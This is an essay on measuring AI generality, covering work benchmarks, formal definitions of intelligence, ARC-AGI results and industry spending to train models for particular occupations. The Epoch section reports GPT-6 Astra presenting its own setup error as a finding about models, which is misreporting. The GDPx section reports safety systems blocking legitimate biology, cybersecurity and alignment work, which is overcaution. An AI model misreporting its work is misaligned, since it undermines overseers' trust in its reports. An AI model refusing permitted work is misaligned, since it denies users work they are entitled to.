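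The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later put Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Mercor had revised the benchmark between the two, so the earlier and later scores may not be fully comparable. All 480 original tasks were public, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones.

### Which occupations should a benchmark include?

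GDPval covers occupations chosen according to their industries' share of GDP and data from O*NET, the American government's database of occupations and their tasks. Researchers at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and computer chips, think this way of choosing them is a mistake. In November 2026 they released a rival benchmark, GDPx, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

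In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that tries to cover many occupations. They argue that AI's effects are uneven and will become more so. They say many tasks already don't justify paying for a model as expensive as Fable 5.2, so people who want to track the best models should test them on the tasks where they are most valuable.

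This is a sensible way to track progress at the frontier, but it makes GDPx a poor sample of paid work, since very few people design chips and many work in government. GDPx is also a questionable sample of intelligence, because a task can be worth little money and still be difficult for a machine, like some of the quick jobs that AI failed on RLI.

RLI started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and, for practical reasons, excluded physical work, work that has to be judged much later (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as the parts of software that users never see). That left 43 categories, and the final projects cover 23. RLI leans towards design and multimedia partly because evaluators can see and hear the results.

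These choices have a large effect on the scores. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 21.3% on RLI and 12% on GDPx, where it was the best model on the day of the launch. A company could truthfully advertise 73.5% as the model's performance on professional work, even though a sceptic could quote 12% just as truthfully.

GPT-6.2 Astra later took the lead on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Kan and colleagues warn that safety systems lowered both scores by sometimes blocking work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. They published a second ranking that left out those three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance, and said that people could argue for either ranking. As with earnings tests, a refusal does not show that a model is unable to do the work, though the blocked tasks still matter to a hospital that wants to use the model.

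### The standard for employees

In its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round of 11 realistic tasks for six models. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to its employees.

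Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in October 2026. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) caution in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI, but at 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

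Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one.

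The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. This matters for general intelligence because people rely on both abilities in an unfamiliar job.

Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on RLI that same month. The results are compatible because RLI measures whether one finished project is as good as one freelancer's, while Epoch's test also requires a model to find its way around an organisation and its habits.

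Epoch's test also has weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. It covers a few tasks at one small research organisation. Even a talented new employee might misjudge the house style on the first day, then learn it after a few corrections. Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch had started to automate it. If a benchmark keeps dropping tasks AI has mastered, its scores will understate how much of the original work AI can do.

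### What the benchmarks leave out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents is that each task is a single exchange, in which the AI receives one set of instructions and delivers the work. People in ordinary jobs go back and forth with clients and colleagues to find out what they want, agree on the details and respond to feedback.

RLI may leave out some of the work of finding out what a client wants. The professional who completed each project also supplied the brief and the input files, and the researchers asked for anything that was missing. A client may have first asked for "something modern" and settled on a style only after rejecting two drafts. If the brief describes that final style, the AI skips a difficult part of the job. RLI also excludes projects that need interaction with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team, such as project management.

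RLI and GDPval also give the AI the information it needs and little else, whereas office workers have to search through emails, old files and several applications. Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelance projects than for office jobs, because freelancers usually start with little background. APEX-Agents deliberately includes irrelevant material, but none of the three benchmarks includes a company's policies, plans or strategy. An employee might know, for example, that a technically excellent proposal is useless because the company is about to leave that market.

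Workers are also responsible for their work after they deliver it. An accountant may have to explain a spreadsheet to a tax inspector a year later, and a web developer may get a call when an update breaks the site. A benchmark that stops when the AI hands over its files can't test whether the AI would later notice a mistake, admit it and fix it. The simulated shops test some of this, but they cover only one kind of business.

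In Messick's terms, these gaps leave part of the property out of the test. Working out what someone wants, deciding which information matters and recovering from mistakes are all plausible parts of general intelligence. But adding them to a benchmark would bring back some of the noise that benchmarks remove. For example, a system's score might depend on whether its simulated client was patient or rude, so designers would have to test each system with many simulated clients.

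### What can someone conclude from a score?

A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that AI can be useful at work. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI mastered all three, professionals would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as many programmers already do. They don't think mastering them would show that AI could replace whole jobs, because the benchmark tasks are too self-contained.

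Mazeika and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about intelligence. They note that a calculator could do the sums that human "computers" once did for a living, but lacked the general cognitive skills to do their next jobs. They argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of those skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. The condition "without overfitting" is crucial, since it excludes a system that succeeds only because its developers trained it on the same kinds of project.

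No system is close to automating all remote work, and RLI covers only part of that work. A score of 41.3% also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across the 23 categories. A system could reach that score by passing about 41% of the projects in every category or, if the categories were equal in size, by passing everything in nine or ten of them and almost nothing in the rest. The first result would be better evidence of breadth, and designers could show which one occurred by publishing a score for each category.

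A low score is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it might seem. Each RLI project compares the AI with a professional who specialises in that kind of work, so RLI is unfair in the same way as MIRI's battery of vocational exams. Few people, if any, could pass 41% of the projects without further training, but that doesn't mean everyone else lacks general intelligence.

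## Is doing many tasks the same as being generally intelligent?

A system could pass 41% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, or even 95%, either by working out what each unfamiliar project requires or because its developers had prepared it for nearly every kind of project in the test.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks. Developers train System A on 900 of them, and it scores 95% on those and 5% on the other 100. Another team trains System B on only 100 of A's 900 tasks, and it scores 60% on all 1,000.

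| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks | 86% | 60% |
| The 100 tasks that neither system has seen | 5% | 60% |

A has more breadth because it can already do more tasks, but B is more general because it copes far better with tasks nobody prepared it for. An employer who needs only the 900 familiar tasks should choose A, but would be wrong to infer from its 86% that it could take on a new line of business.

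A's lead depends on the mix of tasks. Each unfamiliar task lowers A's average and leaves B's unchanged, so B overtakes A once more than 39% of the tasks are new to A. The example shows that a system can do many tasks without being general, but not how often this happens in real systems. The frequency depends partly on how one defines generality, which researchers have tried to do mathematically.

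### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a single formula for intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper describes an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes strategy.

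An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent, π.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
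- Σ means adding up the results for all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A mediocre agent that earns half the reward in the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward, because that program can improve a little in almost any environment.

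The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Oddly, an agent that is excellent at simple games but hopeless at law and medicine could still score well under these weights. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter expect K to differ little between reasonable languages, but a difference of just 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

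Unlike wages, though, these weights don't change with the market. The formula also separates intelligence from luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and you keep each note if you say yes. After you've received twelve notes, the intelligent answer to the thirteenth offer is yes. But the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives that answer, so a person not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. The choice was still intelligent despite the bad outcome, and a founder can likewise be intelligent even if one business fails.

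Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter think a definition can still be useful, and compare intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all and therefore counted as random. Defining AGI as a list of jobs has the same weakness, since developers could prepare a system for each job on the list.

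Developers could, in principle, prepare an agent to score well on universal intelligence too. The environments' weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments account for almost the whole total, and developers could prepare the agent for exactly those. The list would be far too long in practice, but the formula doesn't consider how an agent came to do well.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

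In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence in a way that accounts for a system's preparation. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone reveals little about its ability to generalise. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. Much of the intelligence behind Deep Blue's chess, however, was that of the engineers who built it.

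Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. He traces the idea back to Friedberg, who in 1958 saw two ways to make a machine that could practise a profession. People could work out the profession so exactly that they could tell the machine what to do, or they could build a machine that didn't need to be told. An employment test would not distinguish between these machines, because both could do the job.

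In Chollet's account, intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Leaving out some refinements, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

"Priors" are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning, and "experience" is the relevant information it has received since. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution did not come from training. If a solution from training works unchanged, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. The tasks in the average are the system's "scope", and a claim about human-like intelligence needs a scope as wide as the range of things people can learn.

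Suppose Systems A and B both start with 100 units of priors and gain one unit of experience from each training task. A's 95% on the 900 familiar tasks doesn't raise its score on tasks that neither system has seen. If those unseen tasks have a generalisation difficulty of 1, A scores 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00005, and B scores 0.60 ÷ 200, or 0.003, which is 60 times as much.

Chollet's measure is hard to apply to real systems. It depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general, and AI companies rarely disclose everything they trained a model on. His definition also leaves out things that many people would call intelligence. If two doctors end up equally good, but one needed half the training, Chollet's formula favours the faster learner, though their patients may see no difference. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a fair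 middle position, doubting that intelligence is nothing more than skill-acquisition efficiency but finding it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

The definition also makes generality a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a more efficient learner can apply its intelligence to a wider range of skills, so a learner that is more intelligent in this sense is also more general.

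### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue shape falls until it hits a red line. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement, which people acquire early in life. This keeps solvers' prior knowledge roughly equal, and practice should help little because each puzzle has its own rule and few examples.

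The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, partly by training further on each puzzle during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

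ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The winning score in the first year's competition was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a way to do it. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needed:

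level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, and later levels count for more. An AI could therefore finish every level of every game and still score 63%, if it used 26% more actions than the human baseline on each level.

No leading model scored above 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand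 to track what was happening.

### Does the credit belong to the model?

The two sets of conditions differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
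|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

Two earlier results suggest that the model mattered a great deal to Astra's score, although Constantin (2026) credits the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months before. And in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when GPT-5.6's reasoning was retained and its history condensed, the same two changes that the adapter makes. Sol's official scores were 7.78% on private games and 13.33% on easier public ones, so tripling them would give about 40% at most, far below Astra's 99.9%.

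Remembering one's own reasoning is also useful well beyond these games. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move, except for a few written notes, would play far below their ability. The 99.9% result is therefore probably the better guide to what the whole system can do, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions.

A harness that contains strategies for the games is different, because its designers have done some of the thinking. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after they had seen only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each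 game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This is a sensible method for many problems, but the 99% score was on public games, which the foundation does not count because designers can study them in advance.

### Can developers prepare a system for ARC?

Secret puzzles stop a system from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on millions of similar ones. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and learn from the successes. With enough training puzzles, a new puzzle will closely resemble one the model has already seen, and its generalisation difficulty will fall towards zero. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta,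 although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

That shows Gemini had been exposed to ARC data before, but not how much this helped. For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and tried to discount systems that developers had prepared for this kind of game. It isn't possible to tell from a score alone whether developers had prepared a system in this way.

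Systems that can do very little else also score well above zero on ARC. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The approach has uses beyond grids, since they adapted it to rediscover equations from physics and biology, but neither their system nor Vakde's could do a task like answering an email.

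These systems may learn quite efficiently within a tiny scope. An ARC score is therefore better evidence of general intelligence when it comes from a model that already does many other things, because it can then show that the model's breadth doesn't come entirely from preparation.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is also less demanding than it sounds, because it means that at least two out of ten testers completed each game. Many games had six or more successful testers, but a typical person would probably not finish them all. An AI that reaches 100% has therefore done something few individuals could do.

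The foundation doesn't claim that such a score proves AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each version of the test to look for a remaining gap. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. These tests can show that a system still lacks some human ability, but passing the latest version shows only that the system has closed that one gap.

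Success on ARC does not guarantee success at work either. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that Astra's two results leave open whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra learn these games well, but both fell short of the standard for employees when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's own work. One explanation is that a job requires knowledge and judgement that a short game does not. Another is that learning games quickly is a fairly narrow skill.

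### General but not very capable

Averages leave out another important fact, which is whether a system fails at hard tasks or at random ones. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, and his colleagues measure generality by looking at how a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. They start with a graph of its success rate at each level. "Capability" is the area under the curve. A system is fully general if it solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. The measure has two steps:

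spread = √[capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability)]

generality = 1 ÷ spread

For example, if a system solves everything up to difficulty 5, the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is 2.5. Twice that average equals its capability of 5, so its spread is zero and its generality is unlimited. The table compares it with three other systems on tasks ranging in difficulty from 0 to 10.

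| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Only tasks between 8 and 10 | 2 | 5.7 | 0.18 |

A machine that does only easy things can therefore be perfectly general, unlike a brilliant specialist, which can have almost no generality. This explains the claim that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

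The result depends on how examiners measure difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If examiners measure difficulty by the hours people needed, the AI's curve is roughly flat, like that of the system that solves half the tasks at every level, and its generality is low. Ranking projects by their difficulty for machines could make the same AI look much more general.

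The measure also doesn't distinguish familiar tasks from new ones. If System A's few failures are scattered evenly across difficulties, its spread is 3.5. If System B fails only the hardest 40% of tasks, its spread is zero, so it is more general than A by this measure. But if B's failures are scattered too, its spread is 4.9 and A counts as more general, even though A can do almost nothing its developers didn't train it to do. Examiners who care about new tasks would have to calculate the measure on those tasks alone.

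### Generality without "intelligence"

Some researchers think the whole search for intelligence behind performance is a mistake. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks:

generality = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how likely each task is to come up. The definition doesn't require a fixed list of tasks or a hidden property called intelligence that explains the scores. In the paper's example, engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer just tries to make the robot do well at all three sports, and doesn't need a theory of "athletic intelligence" to do so.

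There is also evidence that intelligence tests can mislead users. People voting on competing answers on the website LMArena did not consistently prefer the language models that did best on the first two ARC tests. High ARC scores also did not reliably predict success at answering questions or extracting information from text. Someone choosing a model for those jobs should test it on them, and Dhar and colleagues are right that asking whether the model is "really" intelligent adds little to that choice.

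But their definition doesn't determine whether System A or System B is more general until someone chooses Q. If all 1,000 tasks are equally likely, A is more general, by 86% to 60%. If Q contains only unfamiliar tasks, B is more general, by 60% to 5%. Choosing between counting workers and counting wages poses a similar problem. Dhar and colleagues do want evaluators to add new tasks as they emerge, and doing so repeatedly would eventually expose A's weakness. In practice, this brings their position closer to Chollet's.

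They recognise that an average can hide important differences, so they adopt a version of Hernández-Orallo's measure. But their version calculates spread from how far the difficulties of the tasks a system solves lie from their average, so it treats a system that solves only tasks of difficulty 8 to 10 as exactly as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 2. The first system fails every easy task, and the original measure was designed to detect that kind of failure.

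The robot example is also less decisive than it looks. The successful engineer's robot learns "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks". If one learned ability explains why the robot plays all three sports well, and perhaps a fourth it has never tried, many people would happily call that ability athletic intelligence.

### When breadth produces generality

The 5% assumed for System A on new tasks was rather pessimistic. A system that learns 900 varied tasks may pick up methods that also work on the other 100. Dhar and colleagues support this by extending a standard result in learning theory, which gives a limit on how far a system's performance on its training examples is likely to differ from its true performance. With n tasks instead of one, the limit shrinks by a factor of roughly √n, so a limit of 20 percentage points on one task becomes about 2 points with 100 tasks.

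That guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same source as the old ones, so it would be little help in predicting performance in an occupation unlike any in the training data. It also limits only the gap between training and true performance, so both could be poor.

A simple model shows why variety can still be so powerful. Suppose every task combines 10 skills out of a possible 200, such as reading a table or spotting a contradiction. After training on 20 random tasks, a system would have practiced all 10 required skills for only about 1% of new tasks. After 100 tasks, that would rise to about 94%. If the system can combine the skills it has learned, this breadth lets it do tasks it has never seen. But if a new job requires a 201st skill, the system will have to learn it, and Chollet's kind of efficiency then matters.

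Language models can know a great deal and still do poorly on new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models trained on enormous amounts of text still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026 unless they could reason before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that language models scored above 90% in many subjects on a broad test of knowledge but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that breadth of knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent challenges.

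"Independent" is too strong, because scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen sharply, and the foundation itself found that models reason best in fields they know well. In April 2026 it argued that such models were still tied to their training and had limited ability to handle new domains. Five months later, Astra nearly completed the foundation's test of unfamiliar games. Extensive training doesn't prevent a system from handling new tasks, and may be how it learned to do so.

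### People prepare too

It can seem unfair to hold a machine's training against it, since human competence also takes years of preparation. A surgeon may train for more than a decade. Even people who have never been to school have brains that evolution shaped for a world of solid objects, gravity and other animals. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not have especially high universal intelligence, because so much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

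The ARC games rely on the same human advantages. They avoid words and cultural symbols, but people already have strong expectations about how objects move and collide. A game that violated all those expectations might be much harder for a person but no harder for a machine.

Comparing amounts of experience doesn't settle the matter. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words by age 20, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. People are far more efficient by that count, but it leaves out everything they learn by seeing and touching, and the evolution that prepared them to learn. Chollet's formula includes priors to account for that preparation, though nobody knows how many words of text would equal the brain's inherited structure.

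People also need long preparation to do skilled work, so a machine that needs it can still be generally intelligent. A surgeon's skill at surgery is, by itself, weak evidence of general intelligence. Stronger evidence is that the surgeon could also learn to run a restaurant, starting badly and improving with practice, without anyone redesigning their brain.

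## Can a test of paid work separate learning from preparation?

AI companies now prepare their models for particular jobs on a large scale. A rising score on paid work could therefore mean that models do better on unfamiliar jobs, or that developers have trained them on work much like the test.

### Training models for occupations

In October 2025, OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. Contractors submitted one financial model a week and fixed any problems a reviewer found before the work went into OpenAI's systems, according to El Chmouri's *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025). They had to follow banking conventions for margin sizes and italicizing percentages, which a junior banker might learn from a few weeks of corrections. A year later, recruiters were advertising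 $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Developers also buy practice environments, often copies of workplace software. Palazzolo mentions copies of Salesforce and Excel in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells such environments, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

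Barber and Denain gathered accounts for Epoch AI from 18 people in or near this industry in early 2026. One environment imitates a Bloomberg terminal, the screen on which traders look up financial data. A typical task is to find the five-year growth rates of several companies. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so developers look for tasks that it solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

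| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing to train a model on one task | $2,400 |

At these prices, a large company could afford to prepare a model for one occupation after another. The US government's database lists 923 occupations. Buying 1,000 tasks for each occupation at $2,000 per task would cost about $1.8 billion, plus $2.2 billion for computing. Many of those occupations are physical, and 1,000 tasks may not be enough to master any of them. But Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year, so the assumption that nobody could automate the economy one job at a time looks much weaker than it did in 2012.

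Another indication of the scale is the revenue of Mercor, which recruits experts to train and evaluate models. It was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information and adds that Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. If they all earned the bankers' $150 an hour, that would buy 2.7 million hours, or the full-time work of about 2,700 people for six months. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI labs "want models that do economically valuable work" (Foody, 2026).

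Mercor sells training material and also publishes APEX-Agents, a test on which the best scores rose sharply during 2026. A supposedly new test may closely resemble the tasks a model has trained on if similar experts wrote them in a similar format. This could happen without Mercor leaking any answers.

Nobody outside the AI companies can tell how much of that rise came from practice. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that further training drove 18 months of gains. That further training could have taught the models general methods of solving problems, particular office skills or both. Even the startups that build training environments often don't know how their customers use them.

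### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) treats the industry's spending on practice for AI models as evidence that the models learn badly. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that paying for this practice is pointless if models will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He infers from the spending that the labs expect their models to go on learning poorly at work.

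Patel's main example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this would be easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist's next small task will be different again. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

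One reply is that the labs need this practice to build an automated AI researcher, which can then discover how to make machines learn properly. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so the plan would not explain why labs pay for training in it.

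Another reply is that training a skill once costs less than learning it again for every customer. Suppose a model could teach itself an unfamiliar accounting program for $5 of computing, but lost the skill at the end of each session. Relearning it over 10 million sessions would cost $50 million. Training the model once would cost about $4.7 million, including a faithful copy of the program, 1,000 tasks and the computing. The developer would pay for the training even though the model could already learn the program. An employee who forgot the program every evening would have a serious weakness, but would still be able to learn.

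Patel accepts this reply for common tools such as web browsers, but he answers that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which no developer can teach a model in advance for every customer. His argument is much stronger for these skills, because ten million customers don't share one laboratory's way of preparing slides. Spending on Excel practice is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to learn. Much better evidence would be how well the model identifies the macrophages after the instruction a new colleague would get.

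### Does practice at one job help with another?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects models that practice on a wide enough range of tasks to generalize beyond those tasks. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, he rejects the idea that developers are trying to teach every skill separately, and compares practice environments to the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, such a model could continue the pattern with a rough statistical estimate.

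Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel three months earlier that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both positions can be true, because training can help a model with new work but help it less than experience would help a person. Measuring this transfer requires training a model on one job and testing it on others.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a fictional online shop for computer parts to train and test a model on customer support. The shop had more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 software tools for using them. They trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks, such as working out whether a customer's parts were compatible. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and an AI judge rewarded each attempt according to the share of an expert's criteria it met. They then tested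 the model on 150 other tasks from the same shop and on outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service for other retailers (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Tasks across 32 software applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these, because its 108 tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers. The model's score there rose by 36% of its starting value, compared with 45% in the shop where it had trained. It also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. The trained model took more steps per task, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that it had learned to explore more thoroughly and verify its work, habits that would help in almost any office.

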